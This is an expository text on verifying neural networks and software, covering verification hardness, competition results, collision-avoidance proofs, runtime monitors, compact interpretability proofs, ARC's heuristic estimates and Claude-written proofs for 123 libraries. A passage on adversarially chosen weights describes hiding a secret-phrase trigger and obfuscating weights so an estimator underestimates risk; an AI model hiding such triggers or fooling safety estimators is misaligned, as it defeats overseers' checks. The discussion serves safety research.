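Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a violation is NP-complete, by turning the 3-SAT puzzle of switches and rules into a network. Each switch becomes an input that is 0 or 1. Suppose a rule is about three switches, and let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be 1 for each switch in the specified position and 0 for the others. One neuron can then compute

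$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if the setting satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The network adds up the values of $y$ for all $n$ rules. The property "the total never reaches $n$" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding violations would also solve 3-SAT.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every switch to 0.5 would satisfy every rule. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring ReLU($\varepsilon - x$) + ReLU($x - 1 + \varepsilon$) to lie between 0 and a tiny number $\varepsilon$. This does not exclude $x$ = 0.5, where the expression is 0. The theorem is still true, and the proof is easy to repair by requiring $x$ − ReLU($2x - 1$) to be 0 for every switch, since this expression is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

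Deciding whether a network can violate a property is NP-complete, so a proof that the property holds may be harder to check than a violation. Anyone can confirm a violation quickly by running the network on the input in question. Nobody knows whether every true property has a proof short enough to check quickly, but most complexity theorists expect that some do not.

Agarwal combines these limits into a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all networks and all inputs. This follows from NP-completeness if P and NP differ. Agarwal also argues, without this assumption, that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish a safe network from an unsafe one that behaves identically on those inputs. This second argument applies to a tester who sees only outputs, whereas Reluplex uses the network's weights and can therefore prove statements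 about infinitely many inputs at once.

### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have become thousands of times faster since 2017, partly because they run on graphics processors. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks, or sets of related problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

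Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds per network for property 1. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours on the networks where it succeeded. Reluplex had also run out of time on property 7, which is false. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

α,β-CROWN first computes rough linear bounds on the network's output. If these are too loose to prove the property, it splits a neuron and bounds each case separately, dropping every case in which the bounds suffice. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

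These percentages depend heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them came from a single benchmark whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons. The results of α,β-CROWN on some other benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
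| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools, though this count includes cases in which a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN had one. Another entrant, SobolBox, may declare a property proved after sampling the network and searching for extreme outputs. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound.

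False proofs can also go unnoticed, because the organisers usually learn that a property is false only when some tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the problems for which they could find a violation, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have got the same score. The organisers include some benchmarks with known answers, among them 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, but until then anyone relying on a result has to assume that the verifier is correct.

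### Local and global properties

Most of these successes cover only a small range of inputs. In the network that computes ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$), if $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the verifier has no cases to split. If $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, both neurons can switch on or off. The same effect in large networks explains how a verifier can handle 138 million parameters when the changes to an image are small enough.

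Proofs take much longer as the region of inputs grows. Katz and colleagues tested whether an ACAS Xu network would give the same advice when each input changed slightly. For one starting point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that it would for changes of up to 0.01, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Developers can train a network to make local proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network in the 2026 competition correctly classified 57% of the images in a standard test set. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the images that no small change to the image would alter the network's correct answer.

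Proving global properties is feasible when a network has few inputs and simple ranges describe them all. The safety certificates in the table have two to six inputs, and the verifier must check every state in a bounded range. By contrast, nobody has a formula that covers every image of a stop sign and nothing else. One can still require that similar images always get similar scores, but checking this means comparing two runs of the network, which doubles the number of neurons the verifier must handle, to 600 for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues could prove this kind of property only for small networks.

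Transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, add another difficulty because their attention mechanism multiplies computed values together and uses exponentials. Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the others. Fixing neurons as on or off does not make these operations linear, so a verifier has to enclose their curves between straight lines. The transformers in the 2026 benchmark had two or three layers and classified about 60% of small images correctly. The designers had simplified them to make verification easier, and the properties allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255. Current chatbots have many thousands of times more parameters, and a useful property would have to cover far more than tiny changes to one input.

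A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same neurons at every step and carrying some values forward. For a fixed number of steps, a verifier can treat each step as a separate copy of the network, so 300 neurons over 100 steps become 30,000. If the number of steps is unlimited and the arithmetic is exact, recurrent networks can simulate any program, which makes the general verification problem undecidable. Several tools in the competition support recurrent networks, but the organisers' overview of the benchmarks includes no recurrent networks.

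### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not say how slow verification must be. To get a more precise answer, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) considers whether a layer of $m$ neurons ever gives the same output for two different inputs. If the hypothesis held, answering this would take at least $2^{cm}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers whether a network with $d$ inputs ever produces a positive output. For networks with two layers, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could run in time

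$$\rho(d) \cdot N^{o(d)},$$

where $N$ is the size of the problem, $\rho$ is any function and $o(d)$ is any quantity that grows more slowly than $d$. In other words, the exponent of $N$ had to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

The proofs of both bounds relied on the hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. The bounds may still be true, but they need new proofs. NP-hardness is unaffected because its proof did not use the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open.

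The new 3-SAT algorithms do not automatically speed up verification either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that they carry over to problems that one can translate into 3-SAT without making them much larger. Even modest growth can cancel the gain. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), one version of the new method solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time

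$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

If a problem with $n$ yes-or-no choices needs $n \log n$ variables when written as 3-SAT, the exponent becomes roughly $n \sqrt{\log n}\, \log\log n$. This is larger than $n$, so trying all $2^n$ combinations would be faster. A straightforward translation of an ACAS Xu network would need far more than 300 variables, because it has to represent the digits of every intermediate sum.

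The practical effect is even smaller. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* finds no general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables on which algorithms of this type could beat the best earlier ones. That threshold is much lower than Szeider's figure for OpenAI's algorithm, but problems of that size are still far beyond any computer.

### From correct advice to no collisions

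All ten ACAS Xu properties specify how a network must order its scores for certain inputs in a single use. Whether the aircraft collide also depends on what happens over the following seconds. For example, Property 3 requires the network not to report the situation as clear when two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn begun at once would move an aircraft only about 20 feet to the side in that time, so the network's advice would hardly affect whether they collide.

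A proof that the aircraft never collide needs a world model that describes how they move and how the pilot and the intruder behave. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published such a proof in 2015 for ACAS X, the related system that advises pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) summarises the form of the theorem: if the encounter starts in a region where the advice is safe, and some initial conditions hold, the aircraft never collide.

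The theorem assumes that the pilot reacts within a certain time and then follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration. It also assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the last assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder also makes choices. It proves that, under stated conditions, the aircraft always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, though a real system must still choose that manoeuvre.

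Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice in a version of the ACAS X table, and found cases in which the table gave advice that had not been proved safe. The developers could then examine those cases before the system went into service. The comparison shows that a theorem about safe advice protects an aircraft only if the installed system gives that advice.

The result was worse for the ACAS Xu networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses whole encounters, in which each turn changes the inputs to the next decision. It finds collisions even though it assumes that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice instantly and the intruder flies straight. In one encounter, the intruder approaches from behind and closes from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 feet in 11 seconds, while the networks advise first a weak and then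 a strong right turn.

These collisions do not contradict the proofs about the networks, because none of the ten properties requires the advice to lead the aircraft out of danger. Adding more properties of the same kind would not help much unless someone also proved that together they prevent a collision. Some current tools do take the vehicle's motion into account. CORA, for example, can analyse a network that steers a car and check that the car keeps a safe distance over a limited period.

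### A small controller that takes over

Engineers can also avoid having to verify the network. Lui Sha and colleagues developed one way to do this in the 1990s, called the simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method). A complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simpler controller could no longer prevent an accident.

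Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall. The safe controller only brakes. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, $a$ the highest possible acceleration and $b$ the deceleration under braking. The monitor decides every $t$ seconds and lets the network drive until the next decision only if

$$d \ge vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v + at)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the farthest the car can travel before the next decision, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $a$ = 2, $b$ = 5 and $t$ = 0.1, the monitor starts braking when the wall is about 43 metres away.

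The proof proceeds one decision at a time. If the car can still stop now and the inequality holds, it will still be able to stop at the next decision, whatever the network does. If the inequality fails, the car brakes and stops in time. So a car that starts with enough room never hits the wall. The proof does not use the network's weights or size, so it would hold for a network of any size.

The proof depends on how the car is modelled. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop from that speed, so braking at 43 metres is too late. A faulty distance sensor or a monitor that misses its deadline could also cause a crash.

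Aircraft collision avoidance needs a similar inequality, and the work on ACAS X provides candidates. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* describes two versions of the condition for safe advice. One states that the aircraft stay far enough apart at all later times, which is easy to understand but slow to check. The other divides possible situations into cases that an aircraft's computer can check quickly. A proof that the fast version implies the clear one would let engineers install the fast version and review the clear one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related method, control barrier functions, to an F-16 test aircraft. These functions define a boundary around the safe states, and the control software adjusts commands that would take the aircraft across it.

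An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its safe controller must always have a manoeuvre available. If a faster intruder can pursue it, there may be no state from which the safe controller can guarantee an escape, leaving the architecture without a fallback. The guarantee also covers only the hazard in the inequality, so the car that never hits the wall may still hit a cyclist beside it. The theorem does not establish that the system will be useful either, since a monitor that keeps the car parked also satisfies it.

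## Proof length and understanding in a small transformer

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use a network's weights but no explanation of what the network has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof. They worked out how some very small transformers find the largest of a few numbers, then used that explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. The shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Later researchers have not obtained a useful bound for a whole language model, even a small one.

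### The task and the network

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, one attention mechanism and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

Mechanistic interpretability means working out a network's algorithm from its weights. In this network's algorithm, each number in the list first gets an attention weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number's value. Each number then raises its own output score in proportion to its share of the attention, and the network outputs the number with the highest score.

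The list 41, 40, 40, 40 is a hard case. If each 40 has a weight of 1, the 41 has a weight of 3.4 and gets 3.4/6.4, or 53%, of the attention. The three 40s share the other 47%, so 41 should win narrowly. If its weight were below 3, the 40s would win. This description leaves out some small effects, such as that of the numbers' order.

### Running every input

Each theorem gives a lower bound $b$ on a network's accuracy. With $v$ possible numbers and lists of length $k$, it has the form

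$$\frac{\text{number of lists the network gets right}}{v^k} \ge b.$$

The proof has two parts. The first is an argument that a checking program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the full record of that program computing $b$ from one network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

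The simplest checking program tries all $64^4$ lists, or nearly 17 million. Its cost is

$$O(v^{k+1} k d),$$

where $d$ is the width of the network, here 32. (The $O$ means "up to a constant factor".) This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and takes about $2^{47}$ operations. For lists of 20 numbers it would take about $2^{148}$, which is roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation that went into training the language model GPT-3.

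### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues first proved that it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers, so if the network is right on all the simpler lists made from [12, 30, 50, 20], such as [12, 12, 50, 20] and [30, 30, 50, 20], it must also be right on the original. The order of the numbers has little effect on the network, so the checking program assumes the worst order each time. This leaves a few hundred thousand cases to check. The proof is about four million times shorter than one by brute force, and it guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

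To shorten the proof further, the program has to avoid checking three numbers together. It can do this by finding the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, but that loses information. Suppose two parts of the network contribute 5 and −4 to the correct answer's lead when the largest number is 30, and −4 and 5 when it is 50. The lead is 1 in both cases. A program that adds the worst value of each part gets −4 − 4 = −8 and cannot rule out a mistake.

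One remedy is to move the second part's average effect for each largest number into the first part before looking for the worst values. In this example, the program then computes the correct lead of 1. On the real networks, this regrouping raised the proved accuracy from 35% to 70%.

| Checking program | Cost grows with | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
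| Three numbers at a time | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with regrouping | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without regrouping | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with coarser approximations | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, 100 of them variations on looking at two numbers at a time. They also tested 604 more networks, most of them on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, the program that looks at three numbers at a time proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

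The 95.3% bound allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million lists, but the networks actually make about 13,000. "Compact" is also a relative term, since a record of $2^{25}$ operations, about 34 million, is too long for anyone to read, though a person can follow the argument that the checking program is sound.

Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that followed the two-step description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of neural networks, where better explanations give shorter proofs or tighter bounds.

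### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, meaning small deviations from the explanation that have no known pattern. If a sum has 100 such deviations, each either 0.1 or −0.1, their total is usually between −2 and 2 when the signs are unrelated. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total as large as 10.

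This happened with the attention weights, which depend on a product of four matrices (tables of numbers). One simple pattern in the product is about 600 times stronger than the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. To avoid the work of finding the pattern, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was worthless.

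The researchers could have shown that the errors mostly cancel by multiplying out the matrices, but they were trying to avoid that work. They suspect that for many networks, no short explanation exists of why such errors do not build up. If so, some true statements about a network's accuracy may have only very long proofs, even when people understand the network's main algorithm.

### How far the method has scaled

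The first networks had no ReLU neurons, but those studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) have 512 each. They represent numbers as angles and add two numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Yip and colleagues found that a network's neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. This let them derive an upper limit on the approximation error without running the network on every pair of numbers. The limit was between 48% and 70% of the exact area, depending on the curve, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to take this into account.

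*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) covers a task that uses the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Given two of them, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. The checking program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. It proved nothing for about half of the 100, although those networks were just as accurate.

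Many of the networks without a useful bound turned out not to work the way the explanation described, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues warn that a poor bound does not show that an explanation is false, because the proof may have been looser than necessary.

In these studies, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers of the network being studied using a shared set of features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, and obtained informative bounds within single layers of neurons but not for the whole model.

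The form of the proof shows why depth is a problem. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the limit on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ the most by which that layer can magnify an earlier error, and $\delta_l$ the new error it adds. Then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

If each layer can triple an error, an error bound of 0.01 grows to about 590 after ten layers, even with no new errors. The actual errors may stay small, but the proof cannot use this unless someone shows why.

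### Assuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggested dealing with the noise by replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has taken this approach. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a reason they are not. The result is an estimate that new arguments may change, unlike the conclusion of a valid proof.

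Suppose an AI system causes harm only when two conditions hold, and each holds for 1% of inputs. These facts prove only that the rate of harm is between 0 and 1%. Presuming the conditions are independent gives an estimate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If someone then notices that both conditions depend on the same word in the input and always occur together, the estimate rises to 1 in 100.

Such estimates would be most useful for rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The estimated probability of the catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Observing it would take about $10^{18}$ samples, while about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions.

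The center wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimates are deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as random sampling in the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

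### Estimates compared with random sampling

The latest results, from May 2026, concern networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output without running it on any input. Take a single ReLU neuron that receives $3x_1 + 4x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the neuron's average output is

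$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 2.$$

In later layers, the sums follow a bell curve only approximately. The method carries forward their averages, spreads and correlations, and can add higher-order corrections using more computation.

For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, random sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. The best new method needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the version with the most corrections did worse than sampling.

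These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method often takes longer to run because nobody has yet optimised the software.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events, and the estimates from sampling were worse than guessing zero.

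All of this depends on the weights being random. Training can create correlations that the method leaves out, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate.

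### When someone chooses the weights or the input

An estimate that is accurate on average can be wrong in the case an adversary chooses. In the example with two conditions, someone who controls the weights could make both conditions depend on the same secret phrase and hide the connection. The estimate would stay at 1 in 10,000 while the true rate was 1 in 100. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If an attacker scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would not reveal the connection.

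The center's answer is to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could help a developer that trains its own network, but not someone who receives only the finished weights. The center accepts that the estimator may have to use parts of this record without verifying them. For example, if training tried many sets of weights and kept one that was dangerous by chance, the record can include this fact, but there may be no short way to check it.

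The center also hopes to reduce networks' estimated probability of catastrophe through training. Such training could reward weights whose risk the estimator underestimates as well as weights that are safe, so the estimator would have to withstand deliberate attempts to mislead it.

Even a correct estimate offers limited protection against someone who chooses the input. If there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs and a random one causes a catastrophe with probability $10^{-18}$, about a trillion inputs cause one, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. The accuracy proofs for the small transformers have the same weakness, because an attacker could pick a list that the network gets wrong. But their bounds hold even if an attacker chose the weights, because the argument that the checking program is correct covers every network of that design.

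## Proofs written by Claude for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as reading images and unpacking files. Theorem's founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, are two of the researchers behind the compact proofs for small transformers. The new proofs fill about 180 million lines, which would take nearly six years to read at one line per second without a break.

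### From fuzz tests to theorems

Formal verification has "historically required years of expert effort", according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Part of that effort goes into writing a specification. Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing a new one for each library by using existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for open-source software.

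Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. For a library that reads and writes documents, it might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data):
    doc = parse(data)
    if doc is valid:
        assert parse(write(doc)) == doc
```

The last line stops the program with an error if a document changes when the library writes it out and reads it back. This test can therefore catch some wrong results as well as crashes.

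A fuzz test tries some inputs, but a theorem can cover all of them. For a compiled program $p$, the theorem has roughly this form:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ with } \mathrm{size}(x) < 64\ \text{MB}, \quad p \text{ exits normally on } x.$$

Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the kernel, or small core, of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs rule out crashes, failed assertions and memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ inputs of the permitted size.

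The theorem to be proved is nearly the same for each program, which made it possible to produce specifications automatically. But each theorem covers only the code that the entry point can reach, so a library function that no fuzz test calls may still crash.

### Why the proofs concern compiled code

The proofs are about the instructions that a compiler produced, not the source code that programmers wrote. The following line of C shows why this matters:

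```
if (x + 100 < x) report_error();
```

A programmer might write this check to catch sums that are too large for the computer's integers. But the C standard does not define what happens when such a sum overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never does and delete the check. A proof about the source code has to account for this rule and rely on the compiler to apply it correctly, whereas a proof about the compiled code deals only with the instructions that remain.

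Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that working at this level also lets one model of the machine serve for every programming language. Nobody has to rewrite old code in a language that is easier to verify.

Claude's proofs use RISC-V, an instruction set that is simpler to describe mathematically than x86, which most servers and desktop computers use. An x86 server runs a different compiled program from the one in the theorem, so anyone who applies the result to that server still has to trust the compiler.

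Other teams have started to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Its proofs concern AArch64, the instruction set of most phones.

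The Claude proofs also model each program as a single thread with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, running on an idealised version of Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists problems the model does not cover, including faulty hardware and errors that arise when several threads run at once. For example, a theorem about one thread cannot rule out that two threads both read a counter at 5, add 1 and write back 6, when the correct result is 7.

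### Scale and bugs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same total as OpenNET. Keles speaks of a billion lines, but neither of the other accounts supports that figure. According to OpenNET, a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The whole project took a few weeks.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A proof attempt can reveal a bug that random testing is unlikely to hit. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit length n from a file, checks that n + 8 is at most 1,000, and then copies n bytes. If n is within 8 of $2^{32}$, the sum wraps around to a small number, so the program accepts n and tries to copy about four billion bytes. Only 8 of the $2^{32}$ possible lengths cause this, so a randomly chosen length has about a 1 in 537 million chance of triggering the bug. A proof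 attempt exposes it immediately, because the proof has to show that every length that passes the check is at most 992, which is false.

One of the bugs that Claude found was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote fixes. Where it changed the code, the theorem is about the repaired version and doesn't protect people who still have the old version installed. Claude found no proof for some entry points. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the previously unpublished trusted components.

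Two further results covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof could not show that this description was right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the differences, in about 850 programs, as known edge cases.

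### An operating-system kernel verified by people

The proof of the seL4 kernel shows how much work this used to take. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, put the total effort for design, programming and verification at about 25 person-years, including inventing new tools. People wrote 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify 7,500 lines of C. Printed out, the proof would fill about 3,500 pages and make a stack half a metre high, compared with about 450 metres for Claude's proofs.

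The seL4 project used about 27 lines of proof per line of C, and Claude's example used about 33 per instruction. These ratios are similar, but a line of C usually becomes several instructions, and seL4's theorem is much stronger. It establishes that the kernel always behaves as its specification prescribes, which implies, among other things, that it never crashes.

seL4's developers made the problem easier through abstraction. Their specification can state that the kernel picks some thread that is ready to run, without mentioning the queues and memory addresses that the C code uses to find one. They then proved refinement, meaning that the specification permits everything the C code can do. If no behaviour that the specification permits ever lets a program write to another program's memory, the C code cannot do so either. Later proofs could therefore work with the short specification and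 leave out most of the detail of the code, which made them far cheaper than the original proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe several such additions, including one about which programs may access what.

Refinement does not preserve every property of a specification. For example, if a specification allows a program to print any number, a program that prints a secret numeric password satisfies it, even though nothing in the specification suggests a leak. To prove that secrets stay secret, the developers needed a specification that left no such choices open.

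A theorem that a program exits normally is less useful for later proofs, because it does not specify what the program computes. Somebody who later wanted to prove that libexpat reads XML correctly would first have to write that specification, though the proof that libexpat does not crash might help with the details of memory use.

### Proofs as a social process

Critics of formal verification predicted unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work, and that a written proof alone is not enough. They expected that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull.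 They also objected that real programs change all the time, so a proof of one version may be worthless for the next.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how well the social process can work. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

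The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related problem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with computer calculations too long for a person to check. Tymoczko held that a proof in the traditional sense must be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is right. Belief in the four-colour theorem rested partly on evidence that a computer had worked properly, so it was more like belief in an experimental result.

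In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq. It has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Mathematicians could now trust a general proof checker that other people use every day for other theorems, instead of programs written for this one problem. Tymoczko's philosophical point still holds, since the evidence still includes a computer. But it is a weak reason for doubt, because people also make mistakes when they check proofs by reading them. A prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year.

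### Reading only the statement and the checker

The usual reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is that nobody needs to read a machine-checked proof, only the statement of the theorem and the code of the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this to AI, arguing that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again.

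Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A mathematician who accepts the axioms, the checker and the one-line statement doesn't need to check the 13 million lines by hand.

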